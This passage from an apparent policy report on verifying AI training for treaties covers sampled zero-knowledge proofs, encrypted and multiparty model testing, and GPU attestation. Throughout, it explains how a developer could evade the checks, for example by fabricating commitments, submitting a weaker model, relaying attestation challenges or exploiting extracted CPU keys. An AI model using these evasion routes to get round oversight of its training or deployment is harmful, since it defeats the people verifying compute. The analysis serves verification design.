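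Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues connect their approach with the PCP theorem, which shows that a prover can rewrite any proof so that a verifier who reads only a few random places will probably notice if the claim is false. The rewriting is essential because it spreads the effect of a single error over much of the text. An ordinary training record doesn't spread errors this way, so a single false step affects only one place in the record.

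*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method meant to make at least some small changes detectable. At every step, the trainer multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, and records a hash of the result, which is called a sketch. Changing only a few weights always alters the sketch, because so small a change can't cancel out in every column. If the sketch condenses each row of 4,000 weights into 40 numbers, a change to a row must alter at least 41 weights to stay hidden. Occasional replays check that the training steps follow the declared program. In a run with 2 billion weights, the method made training take at most 19% longer, although the fast version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a piece of obfuscated software on its own machines.

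The sketch helps when a developer alters only a few weights, but it doesn't help if the developer cheats in only a few training steps. A developer that swaps in a forbidden model at one step can openly record the new model's sketch, and only replaying that step would show that training didn't produce the new weights.

### The architecture of June 2026

The most detailed plan for sampled proofs of a large training run is the one by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. It works as follows:

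1. Before training, the trainer publishes a hash that commits it to a training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification lists every operation in a step, the number format and the order of additions. It stays private.
2. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one step on them and proves that the step followed the specification. This "genesis proof" is meant to show that the specification describes a program the trainer's hardware really runs.
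3. During training, the trainer's chips hash six sets of intermediate values per layer at every step and add the hashes to a chain. Meanwhile, a network tap or a similar device hashes the traffic between servers.
4. Once the record is frozen, the auditor reveals the seed. For each selected calculation, the trainer loads the stored weights, repeats the work on its own GPUs, and gives the intermediate values to the proof program.
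5. The resulting proof shows that these values match the hashes from the run and that the sampled calculations are correct. Where a value crossed the network, the proof also shows that it matches the tap's record.

The auditor receives hashes and a proof of about 200 kilobytes. Unlike an auditor using ZKAudit, it doesn't learn the model's architecture. Each proof can also include a running total of the FLOP used and show that it is below a limit the trainer declared at the start.

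The proofs cover the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs perform, whereas earlier systems prove an integer version of the calculation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues split each floating-point number into its sign, exponent and significant digits, and use integer equations to prove that every multiplication, addition and rounding is correct. This lets the proof refer to the hashes made during the run.

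It also makes each proved operation take much more computation. The sumcheck protocol relies on sums that come out the same in any order, and floating-point sums don't, so the proof has to recompute each selected entry of a matrix product one multiplication at a time. To limit this work, the auditor first samples a few steps or layers and then, for most matrix products, samples 4,605 entries of the result. The 10^−20 chance of missing an error applies only to the second sample, and only if at least 1% of the entries are wrong. The first sample is far more likely to miss a violation. If 1% of all steps contain a violation, a sample of 1,000 steps misses all of them about once in 23,000 cases.

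### Estimated cost and timetable

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the following costs for a $100 million run on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the training repeat exactly | $1.6 to 8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate values | $0.5 to 1.5 million |
| Proofs of 10,000 single operations, 500 layers, 100 chains of six layers, and 10 full steps | About $326,000 |
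| Total | Roughly $2 to 10 million |

The proofs are by far the cheapest of these items because they cover so little. On the paper's assumptions, $326,000 pays for proving about one in three trillion of the run's multiplications, and each proved multiplication costs roughly ten billion times as much as an ordinary one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the estimate by Baker and colleagues. That is a fair comparison of what a developer would pay, but the saving comes from proving very little, and the two estimates are for different guarantees. Proving all 100,000 steps, even with sampling inside each step, would cost $1.4 billion at the paper's price of $14,000 per step.

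Several of the inputs are guesses. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, with a range of 50 to 150, and that a GPU can prove a million constraints per second. They say the GPU speed may be optimistic and plan to measure both. *ZKBoost* describes an earlier method that needs hundreds to thousands of constraints for a single floating-point operation. Constraints in different systems aren't strictly comparable, but even at 1,000 constraints per multiplication and addition, the proofs would cost about $3.6 million, which would still be affordable.

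A more serious concern is that the estimate for a full step uses a batch of only 2,048 tokens. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, a run of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 405 billion weights and 100,000 steps would process about 156 million tokens per step. Each weight's gradient is the sum of contributions from all of these tokens, so recomputing even a sample of the gradients would take far more work than the estimate allows. The auditor could instead sample single texts within a step, but would then also have to check that the gradients of all the texts add up to the recorded update, and the published breakdown has no item for this check.

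Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who invented the design, expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029. They compare this with six to ten years for purpose-built verification chips. They say their estimate depends on coordinated progress in several fields. The costs at full scale are also projections.

### Exclusions, open problems and the outside witness

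The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes reinforcement learning, training that spans several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, in which a small network called a router decides which groups of weights process each token. The trainer can't list the router's decisions in advance, so it would have to commit to them during the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to add all of these without a redesign, and acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important. Until they are added, a treaty that relied on the design would leave out a good deal of current practice, and a developer might be able to avoid the proofs by choosing an excluded method.

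The paper lists 13 open problems, including how to repeat computations exactly but faster, tell hardware faults from cheating, and convert real training code into the private specification. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider three critical: an attention program that repeats exactly with little overhead, a reliable way to match network traffic to the values in the model, and a working proof of backpropagation. They call backpropagation the riskiest because a fundamental obstacle there would force them to rethink the protocol.

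Without a check against network traffic, the auditor would have only the commitments the trainer produces, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the trainer could fabricate consistent ones for "phantom computations". A network tap owned by the auditor would tie the commitments to traffic that actually passed between the machines. But NVIDIA's widely used software for moving data between GPUs has no stable public format for what it sends, so a given number in the model has no fixed place in the recorded traffic. The tap also can't record traffic between chips in the same server. A weaker variant uses a programmable network card that signs its own reports. The card is easier to install but could be compromised through its firmware or supply chain.

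The security analysis doesn't cover a compromised tap or one that colludes with the trainer. A negotiator would therefore have to trust a physical device as well as the mathematics. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also relies on network taps and random sampling from committed records, but its preferred design evaluates the samples in an isolated facility. Zero-knowledge proofs are its tentative "plan B", in case they mature and become the better choice.

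### Has anyone proved backpropagation?

The June 2026 paper claims in its overview of the open problems that no one has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least 10^6 weights. Taken literally, this is wrong. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presented Kaizen, which proved complete training steps for an image network with 10 million weights. Each step used a batch of 16 images, and the proof was 1.63 megabytes and took 130 milliseconds to check. *zkDL* (2023) had already reported proofs of the forward pass, backward pass and weight update for another network with over 10 million weights, at less than a second per step.

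The paper's review of earlier work cites *zkDL* for models with tens of millions of weights and mentions that VeriLoRA proves backward passes during fine-tuning. Its detailed entry on the problem claims more narrowly that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. It sets the goal of producing such a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The transformer must have at least 10^6 weights, and the gradients must match the GPU's results bit for bit.

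Kaizen and zkDL don't meet that goal, since they prove training for image networks in finite-field arithmetic. The two accounts are therefore compatible if one goes by the detailed entry. Sceptics can't cite the overview as evidence that proofs of backpropagation don't exist. Kaizen isn't evidence that the new design already works either, because the design's link between proof and hardware depends on a bit-exact floating-point version, which is still missing.

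### One token in a billion

A discussion on the online forum LessWrong in the summer of 2026 applied the same idea to inference. It concerned Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project that includes checks that data centres use their chips only to run approved models, not to train new ones. The opening post was by a self-described non-expert who had measured the overhead of proving that a committed model produced a given token. The overhead was a factor of more than a million on very small models and inputs.

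The author argued that this was acceptable. If a data centre sets aside 0.1% of its compute for proofs, and proving a token takes 10^6 times as much compute as generating it, the data centre can prove 10^−3/10^6 = 10^−9 of its tokens, or one in a billion. A dishonest operator could then expect to produce around a billion false tokens before being caught, which amount to a few gigabytes of smuggled data. One person, apparently a contributor to Plan A, replied that the neglect of sampling was "a simple oversight" and that its author had assumed the operator would have to prove every token.

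The same commenter then reported an objection from specialists that the prover might have to prove the processing of the entire context, because a model's next token depends on all the earlier ones in the conversation. With an average context of 10,000 tokens, this would multiply the work by about 10,000.

The original author replied that commitments avoid this. For each token it has processed, a language model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, and uses them to produce the next token. If the operator publishes hashes of all the keys and values, the verifier can select a single step and have the operator prove that it produces the right token and the right new keys and values from the earlier committed ones. If the earlier keys and values were false, some earlier step was false too, and the verifier had a chance of selecting that step.

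This answer seems right in principle. The proof wouldn't have to recompute the stored values for the whole context, but it would still have to read them, and the measurements on tiny inputs hardly reflected that work. While writing out the step, however, the author noticed a mistake in the earlier estimate. A false step can smuggle out data in the keys and values as well as in the token. The author put the keys and values at about 30 kilobytes per token for a large current model, using a figure from ChatGPT. A billion false steps could therefore carry about 30 terabytes, so the author raised the estimate from gigabytes to tens of terabytes.

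The specialists' method would lead to a similar figure, about 30 terabytes. Proving the full context would reduce the sample to one token in 10^13, but then only the tokens themselves could carry hidden data, at about 3 bytes each.

The author still thought this "doesn't seem too bad", but a few gigabytes can't hold the weights of a frontier model, while 30 terabytes could hold about thirty copies of a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Thirty terabytes also isn't a hard limit, because with one token in a billion sampled, an operator that falsifies a billion steps still escapes detection 37% of the time. The chance of detection reaches 99% only after about 4.6 billion false steps, or nearly 140 terabytes. Setting aside 1% of compute for proofs would cut all these amounts by a factor of ten, as would a tenfold drop in the compute needed for a proof.

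## Telling confidentiality apart from verifiability

A zero-knowledge proof hides the prover's data and also shows that a computation was correct, but most of the other tools in treaty proposals do only one of these jobs. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, offer a framework that keeps the jobs apart. It lists five properties that a flow of information may need:

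- Input privacy: someone can compute on the data without seeing it.
- Output privacy: the result reveals no more about the data than the parties intended.
- Output verification: the result came from the agreed computation.
- Input verification: the data came from the agreed source.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the arrangement without approval from those entitled to give it.

The table compares common tools on the first four. Multiparty computation has two rows because some of its protocols assume that the parties follow the rules and others don't.

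| Tool | Are the inputs hidden? | Is the output limited? | Is the computation proved correct? | Are the inputs proved genuine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, from the server | No | No | No |
| Multiparty computation, semi-honest | Yes, unless the parties collude | To the agreed result | No | No |
| Multiparty computation, malicious | Yes, unless the parties collude | To the agreed result | Yes | No |
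| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes, from the verifier | To the public inputs and the truth of the relation | Yes | Only as far as the relation tests them, for example with signatures |
| Confidential computing | Yes, if the chip is secure | To what the program releases | Yes, if the chip is secure | No |
| Differential privacy | No | Yes | No | No |

Differential privacy adds random noise to a result, so that including or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, e^ε. With ε = 0.1, the change is at most about 10%. The noise protects people in a dataset from readers of the published result, but whoever calculates the result sees every record.

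Hiding the inputs doesn't limit what the output reveals. If two companies use multiparty computation to add up their compute, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's.

The last column is almost empty because of the source-integrity gap described earlier. The row for zero-knowledge proofs is also easy to misread because, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out, people in the cryptocurrency industry often use "ZK" for proofs that are merely short. Such a proof can be sound without hiding anything, so a negotiator who needs secrecy should ask whether a "ZK" system is actually zero-knowledge.

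### Computing on encrypted numbers

In a toy version of homomorphic encryption, a server does arithmetic on single digits it can't read. The client has a secret key, 997, and encrypts each digit by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 997 to it.

1. The client encrypts 2 as 2 + 10 × 1 + 997 × 5 = 4,997, and 1 as 1 + 10 × 2 + 997 × 3 = 3,012. It sends both to the server.
2. The server has a model with the weights 3 and 2. It calculates 3 × 4,997 + 2 × 3,012 = 21,015 and returns the result.
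3. The client divides 21,015 by 997, which leaves 78, and keeps the last digit, 8. This is correct, since 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8.

An attacker could guess a key this small, so real schemes use far larger numbers. The multiples of 10 are called noise, and they grow with every operation. Multiplying the two encrypted numbers still gives the right answer, because the remainder is 12 × 21 = 252, which ends in 2. Multiplying by 4,997 once more should give 4, but the noise is now too large for the key. The remainder would be 252 × 12 = 3,024, which is more than 997, so dividing by 997 leaves 33 and the client reads 3. Real systems avoid this by bootstrapping, a procedure that resets the noise but takes a lot of computation.

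*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) describes how this works for AI models. The server keeps the weights unencrypted. It can only add and multiply, so it approximates other functions with polynomials. This reduces the accuracy of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, by 0.2 to 0.4%.

The toy example also shows why encryption by itself doesn't verify anything. A dishonest server could ignore its weights and return 4,997 + 3,012 = 8,009. The client would divide by 997, get a remainder of 33, and accept 3 as the answer. The client can't tell 8,009 from an honest result because the scheme has to allow any calculation on the encrypted numbers. If a regulator sends a company encrypted test questions, the company can't read them, but the regulator gets no evidence about which model answered.

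### Computing with shares

In multiparty computation, the parties split each secret into shares that look random. Suppose a company wants to multiply its secret weight, 6, by a regulator's secret test value, 7. All sums wrap around at 100.

1. The company splits 6 into 81 and 25, which add up to 106 and so to 6. It keeps 81 and sends 25. The regulator splits 7 into 40 and 67, keeps 67 and sends 40.
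2. Adding the secrets would now be easy. The company adds its shares and gets 21, the regulator gets 92, and together these make 13.
3. Multiplying takes some preparation. The parties need shares of two random numbers that neither knows, here 5 and 9, and of their product, 45. The company holds 30, 62 and 11, and the regulator holds 75, 47 and 34.
4. The parties use their shares to work out 6 − 5 = 1 and 7 − 9 = −2, and both see these differences. The differences reveal nothing about 6 and 7, because 5 and 9 are random and remain secret.
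5. The company calculates 11 + 1 × 62 − 2 × 30 − 2 = 11. The regulator calculates 34 + 1 × 47 − 2 × 75 = −69, which wraps around to 31. Together these make 42.

The last step works because 6 × 7 = (5 + 1) × (9 − 2), and the parties hold shares of everything they need to multiply this out. The three prepared numbers are called a Beaver triple. Each multiplication needs a new triple and an exchange of messages, although one exchange can cover many multiplications.

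This protocol is secure only against semi-honest parties, which follow the rules but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. A malicious party may do anything. If the company reported 6 instead of 11 at the end, the result would be 37. If the result were a risk score, the company would have lowered it by 5 without knowing what it was, and the regulator couldn't tell.

Protocols that guard against malicious parties usually attach a tag to every value. The tag is the value times a secret number that neither party knows, and the parties hold the tag in shares, as they do the value. To lower the result by 5 unnoticed, the company would also have to lower the tag by 5 times the secret number, which it could only guess.

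The semi-honest assumption, that parties follow the protocol but may try to learn each other's data, may suit two hospitals that want to pool data without breaking privacy law, but it doesn't suit a treaty, whose verifier has to expect cheating. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), for example, proves its fast protocol for language models secure against one semi-honest party. It is standard in the field to call such a system "secure", so a negotiator has to check which kind of security it has.

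Even a maliciously secure protocol can't tell whether the company's weight was really 6.

### Measured costs for language models

*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, under homomorphic encryption. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026), a server generated text from a much smaller model, GPT-2 small, while the client stayed offline.

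| Source | Model | Computation | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | BERT-Base | One pass | One H100 / eight H100s | 15.0 s / 4.9 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Processing a prompt with 128 private tokens | One H100 / eight H100s | 94.5 s / 25.3 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Processing the prompt | One H100 | 4,630 s |
| Kanpak and Unat | GPT-2 small | Generating each token | One H100 | 544 s |

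Without encryption, an H100 can read Llama-3-8B's 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory in about 5 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for such a short prompt takes less than that. Encryption therefore makes this about 20,000 times slower, a higher overhead than most of the figures for zero-knowledge proofs. The overhead has fallen quickly, though. On an A100, You and colleagues ran BERT-Base in 24.6 seconds, using an encrypted algorithm whose developers had reported 602 seconds.

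Text generation is slow in Kanpak and Unat's tests because the server also has to choose each token and feed it back into the model under encryption. A reply of 100 tokens would take about 16 hours. In other systems, the client decrypts each token and sends it back, which a regulator who stays online could easily do.

Some published totals are estimates. *Cachemir* (2026) estimates the complete running time from separate measurements of its parts, and Huang and colleagues extrapolated the time for a BERT-Base layer that didn't fit on their GPU.

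How long a multiparty computation takes depends heavily on the network. Huang and colleagues assume that a message's round trip takes 70 milliseconds between distant data centres and 0.02 milliseconds within one. A computation with 1,000 successive exchanges would therefore spend 70 seconds waiting on the slow network and 0.02 seconds on the fast one. They treat the slow network as the realistic case because two servers in one provider's building might collude. Rival states have little reason to collude, so they could perhaps each put a guarded server in the same neutral building.

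Some newer protocols exchange fewer messages but need much more preparation. The parties generate several gigabytes of single-use keys for every run of the model, so a test of 1,000 questions would use up thousands of gigabytes. Ma and colleagues report that their version is 1.24 to 1.50 times faster than the previous best on BERT and GPT-style models, with keys 20 to 24% smaller. By default, they assume that the weights are public and only the user's input is secret. A company undergoing a test would want its weights to be secret, which their method also supports.

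For larger models, *FESC* (2026) cites a paper titled "Secure inference of LLaMA-7B in five minutes". The five-minute figure is hard to use without knowing the number of tokens, the number of servers and the network speed.

All of these measurements are for finished models. Training would be much harder to encrypt. The weights depend on the data, so after the first update they would be encrypted too, and the server would have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other instead of by plain weights. Whoever held the key would also control the finished model. At the speed reported by You and colleagues, the forward passes for a trillion tokens of training text would take over 23,000 years on one H100, not counting the gradient computations. Neither homomorphic encryption nor multiparty computation is a realistic way to train a large model today.

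Testing a finished model under homomorphic encryption is far more feasible than training one. A multiple-choice question only requires processing the prompt, which yields the values from which the model picks its next token. Running a thousand short questions through Llama-3-8B would take one H100 about 26 hours. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 405 billion would take about 55 chip-days, which any large AI company could supply. Nobody has shown that the method stays accurate at that size. Still, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) is probably too pessimistic about such tests when it calls homomorphic encryption impractical "by several orders of magnitude" for this kind of model.

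### Testing a model that the regulator can't see

Suppose a regulator wants to know how often a company's model gives useful help with cyberattacks. The company won't hand over the weights. The regulator won't reveal its questions, because the company could then train the model to avoid answering them. They use a maliciously secure protocol that runs the model on the questions, grades the answers and reveals only that 2% were dangerous.

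Both sides have kept their secrets, and the arithmetic is correct. But the company may have entered an older, weaker model, or a copy it had trained to refuse almost everything, in which case the 2% is an accurate score for the wrong model.

If the company commits to its weights before the regulator picks the questions, and the protocol checks that the weights the company enters match that commitment, the company can no longer fit the model to the questions. But it can still commit to the weak model. The check also slows the protocol, because hash functions consist largely of operations on single bits, which are awkward to compute with shares of ordinary numbers.

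To rule out the weak model, the regulator needs an input check that ties the commitment to something outside the protocol, such as the hash of the last checkpoint from a monitored training run. If the regulator accepted any checkpoint, the company could enter one from before the model learned to write attacks. The company also needs protection, because a regulator might choose inputs whose outputs reveal the weights. Releasing one score for a thousand questions reveals much less than releasing every answer.

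Random challenges, described earlier, can then tie the same commitment to the deployed model. With all three measures, the score applies to a model that the monitored run produced and the company serves.

Bicakci describes a similar case with confidential computing. A public agency uses a language model to help assess grant proposals, and keeps the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. For each proposal, a protected chip signs a record containing hashes of the original file and of the cleaned-up text that the model received, an identifier for the model and rules, and the resulting assessment. An auditor can then detect the use of a wrong model or a proposal with a missing section. Bicakci says the record doesn't show that the assessment was fair or scientifically correct. The auditor also has to trust the chip's signature.

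### Combining the properties

Supporters of these tools can fairly reply that they can be combined, which is what Trask and colleagues intended their framework for. Multiparty computation can protect the inputs, and differential privacy can protect the output. Signatures can show where data came from, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the computation was correct. A rule that several parties must approve every new query can provide flow governance.

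In verifiable homomorphic encryption, the server adds a proof that it ran the agreed function. In the toy example, it would commit to the weights 3 and 2 and prove that 21,015 is 3 × 4,997 + 2 × 3,012. But the two overheads multiply. If proving the encrypted computation took 1,000 times as long as running it, a question that takes Llama-3-8B 94.5 seconds would need 26 hours of proving. The factor might be lower, because encrypted computation already uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, which suits proof systems better than floating point. The regulator could also ask for proofs of only a random sample of answers.

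Malicious security adds much less overhead to multiparty computation. The parties process a tag along with every value, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, and they also check the prepared random numbers. Ma and colleagues cite SHARK, a system that offers this kind of security for AI models. A protocol like this with a commitment check seems more practical for a regulator's test. However, it gives assurance only to the parties who take part, whereas anyone can check a published proof.

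### Checks that need outside judgement

The regulator's test assumed that a program could grade the answers. A real test might need an expert to judge whether an answer would help an attacker, or a laboratory to try it out. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) study such cases in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. They model the expert or laboratory as an oracle, a function that the prover and verifier can both query but cannot look inside. They ask whether a prover can always show, without revealing its secret data, that the data passes a check involving the oracle.

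They prove that it can't. One of their illustrations is a company that claims to have a secret molecule which passes every laboratory test. Picture a table with a row for each possible molecule and a column for each test, where a zero means a pass. The company claims that some row is all zeros. In the proof, the entries are random bits, and with m columns there are 2^m rows, so the table has no all-zero row about 37% of the time. The argument then runs as follows:

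1. A cheating prover picks a random row in a table that has no all-zero row. It pretends that this row is all zeros and otherwise behaves exactly like an honest prover.
2. A verifier that never looks up this row sees the same thing as it would if the row really were all zeros. It must accept in the honest case, so it also accepts the false claim.
3. To avoid this, the verifier has to look up the row. But it can do so only if it knows which molecule to ask about, and that is the secret.

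The result holds even if the prover and verifier are both allowed to work much longer than the original check takes. It also rules out a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule but not enough to identify it. Debate, in which a second AI system argues against the first, doesn't help either. If the opponent has the secret, it can reveal it to the verifier. If not, the opponent and the verifier together are in the same position as the single verifier above.

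If the oracle signs each answer together with the question, the prover can collect the signed answers and prove in zero knowledge that they are valid and that its data passes the check. The verifier then doesn't need to query the oracle. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every such check if secure hash functions exist. But the expert or laboratory acting as the oracle sees the secret data, and the verifier has to trust it to sign only true answers and protect its signing key.

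The impossibility result uses an oracle built from random bits to show that no method works for every possible oracle. Particular checks may have structure that makes them easier to verify, so the result doesn't mean that AI training is unverifiable. It also doesn't affect checks that are ordinary programs, such as ZKAudit's audit functions. It does give the parties to a treaty a reason to settle early who will make any human judgements and whether both sides would let that person see the evidence.

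### Hidden weights, visible architecture

A developer may also want to hide its model's architecture, meaning the number and size of the layers and how they connect. Most zero-knowledge systems for AI don't hide it. The verifier needs to know which relation the proof is about, and the system builds that relation from the architecture, with a set of equations for each layer. The weights are values that go into the equations, so they can stay secret. Multiparty computation has a similar limit, because both parties must know which operations to perform. Ma and colleagues, for instance, treat the architecture as public.

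The architecture can reveal a model's size. A standard language model has roughly 12 × L × d² weights, where L is the number of layers and d is its width. If the relation shows that a model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, a rival can work out that it has about 6.4 billion weights. A compute limit may require the developer to disclose this number anyway, but the details of a new layer design could be very valuable to a competitor.

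A proof can hide the architecture if the relation treats the model's program as part of the witness. The verifier then learns that some committed program ran correctly, but not what the program does. A developer could commit to a program that trains nothing, or that leaves out half the work, and prove that it ran correctly. This is why the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, which keeps the training specification private, needs its "genesis proof" and network tap.

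## Tying a cryptographic statement to a physical chip

A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key, but not which device holds the key or where that device is. A signing key is only a number, often 256 or 384 bits long, and anyone who copies it out of a chip can sign the same statements on a laptop. A verifier therefore needs some reason to believe that only one particular chip can use the key.

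Chip makers try to supply that reason with a hardware root of trust. It consists of a key and a small amount of circuitry that signs reports with the key but never releases it. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, this circuitry can be inside or outside the device.

Chips commonly get their keys in one of two ways. The maker can burn a random number into tiny fuses in the silicon, or the chip can derive the key from a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose behaviour depends on small variations that the factory can't control. In one type of PUF, each memory cell settles at 0 or 1 at power-on, depending on slight differences between its transistors. A block of these cells gives nearly the same pattern every time on one chip and a different pattern on any other. Error correction corrects for the few cells that vary, and the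 result is the key. An attacker who opens a switched-off chip then finds no stored key, but the chip still has to reconstruct the key whenever it signs. A PUF also doesn't show where the chip is.

### From the fused key to the signed report

The protection scheme of NVIDIA's H100 is a good example because outsiders have studied it closely. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed it from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages, because NVIDIA publishes only an overview. The GPU can't use the scheme alone. It needs a server processor (CPU) that can run a confidential virtual machine, an encrypted area that the server's own operating system can't read. Software in this area checks the GPU as follows:

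1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into the GPU's fuses. Only one security processor inside the GPU can read it.
2. NVIDIA signs a certificate for the matching public key. This certificate belongs to a chain of five that ends in NVIDIA's root certificate.
3. When the GPU starts, permanent code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware (the chip's built-in software) before running it. The GPU then combines its fused secret with hashes of the firmware to derive an attestation key, and certifies this key with its identity key.
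4. The checking software verifies the certificates, using its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
5. It sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and requests a report. The signed answer has to include the nonce, so the owner can't replay an old report.
6. The GPU returns a report with 64 measurements, most of them hashes of firmware and settings, signed with the attestation key.
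7. The software compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA has signed. If one doesn't match, the GPU fails.

The CPU signs its own report on the software that the confidential virtual machine started with. A remote verifier needs both reports because it has to know that trustworthy software checked the GPU.

Responses to certificate revocation checks also need a nonce. Without one, a chip's owner could replay a response from before NVIDIA revoked the certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* lists this nonce as optional, so a careful verifier has to confirm that the response contains it.

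Such reports are attractive because they add little overhead. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on a server with eight B200s, a newer chip than the H100. Protection slowed inference by 1 to 3% with well-configured software and by 30 to 40% with some standard settings. It slowed training by 10 to 13%, because the GPUs had to encrypt everything they sent each other. If that applied to a $100 million run, protection would cost somewhat over $10 million, compared with $100 billion for a zero-knowledge proof at an overhead of 1,000 times. The tests also show that the scheme can now protect several GPUs working together, whereas Gu and colleagues could use it on only one GPU at a time on their H100 server. But large runs use many servers, and Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai,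 measured only one. They also assumed that the scheme was secure.

### Trusting the maker

NVIDIA creates the identity key, signs the certificate and the firmware, publishes the reference values and answers revocation queries. Other companies' services don't remove this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service checks Intel's part of the evidence but forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA, and it returns no result if NVIDIA's service is down. Customers can check GPUs on an isolated network by hosting a local copy of NVIDIA's data, but NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says this requires an agreement with the company.

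A British bank that rents American GPUs may be content with that. A Chinese inspector checking an American developer has more reason to worry, since the US government might order NVIDIA to certify a key that belongs to no GPU. The developer could then sign any report with this key, and every certificate would be valid. An American inspector would have the same problem with chips from Huawei, which has its own plans for confidential computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could perhaps take over the maker's authority to approve firmware. That would reduce the maker's power over software, but the maker would still have designed the chip.

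### What 10,000 valid reports leave open

Suppose an inspector receives valid reports from 10,000 GPUs that a developer has declared. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a successful check of a Hopper GPU, the H100's generation, shows that NVIDIA made the GPU and that it is running in confidential mode. The measurements also show that it started with approved firmware. Since each GPU has its own key, the inspector also knows that at least 10,000 such GPUs exist, provided no key has leaked.

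The reports don't show what the GPUs computed. They cover firmware and settings, which are the same whether the GPU trains a model or answers customers' questions. The CPU's report can help if it includes the hash of a training program that the inspector approved in advance. That program could commit to the weights as it runs, which would let a verifier link the commitment to the machine. The proofs in earlier sections don't provide that link. But the program would still accept whatever data the developer gave it.

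They also do not show where the GPUs are. A computer in the declared building could forward each challenge to a GPU elsewhere and send back the answer. The nonce guarantees only that the answer is new. A time limit may establish which country the GPU is in, but not which building. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer arrives within 5 milliseconds of the challenge, the GPU must be within 750 kilometres, because the signal has to travel there and back.

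Cloud customers can mostly ignore this problem. They send their data through an encrypted channel that only the attested machine can read, so their work runs on protected hardware wherever that hardware is. Under a treaty, however, the developer supplies the work, and can use one set of GPUs to answer the inspector's challenges while training a forbidden model on another.

That other set would never appear in the reports. Gomes (2026), who argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* for governing AI through attestation in chips, mentions a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 GPUs, enough for what Baker and colleagues call a large cluster. All of them would presumably have genuine keys and could produce valid reports, but only if somebody requested them.

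A chip's report can't show that the silicon matches its design, because the silicon produces the report. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* cites a demonstration in which researchers hid a malicious change in a chip without adding circuits or changing its layout. Such a change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

Outsiders can't fully check the design from public documentation either. Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register they could reach on a protected H100, about 4.2 million positions. NVIDIA's firewall hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 returned values, and no public document explains what those registers do. The researchers also found that some of the bookkeeping data passing between the CPU and GPU was not encrypted. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

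### What the attacks of 2025 changed

In 2025, academic teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secrets from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, including the keys that sign attestation reports. The first Intel results covered an older generation of processors, but in October researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University extended them to newer ones, including the Xeon 6, as Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms.

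The attacks targeted CPUs, but SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys also compromise NVIDIA's scheme and let an attacker run AI workloads with no protection. The software that checks the GPU runs in the CPU's protected area, so an owner who can forge the CPU's report can also claim that the checking software ran when it didn't.

Both vendors declared the attacks out of scope. Intel said that its memory encryption was never intended to stop them and that it would not issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It noted that some newer processors have an optional mode that adds protection against one of the earlier attacks. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

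Vendors do fix some flaws that require physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that lies outside the company's threat model, but AMD released fixes for it in December 2025 anyway. Vendors also fix flaws they consider in scope. For example, researchers at ETH Zurich told AMD in August 2025 about a way for a malicious cloud host to forge attestation reports, and Tom's Hardware reports that AMD has issued patches for three generations of processors.

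### An opponent who owns the building

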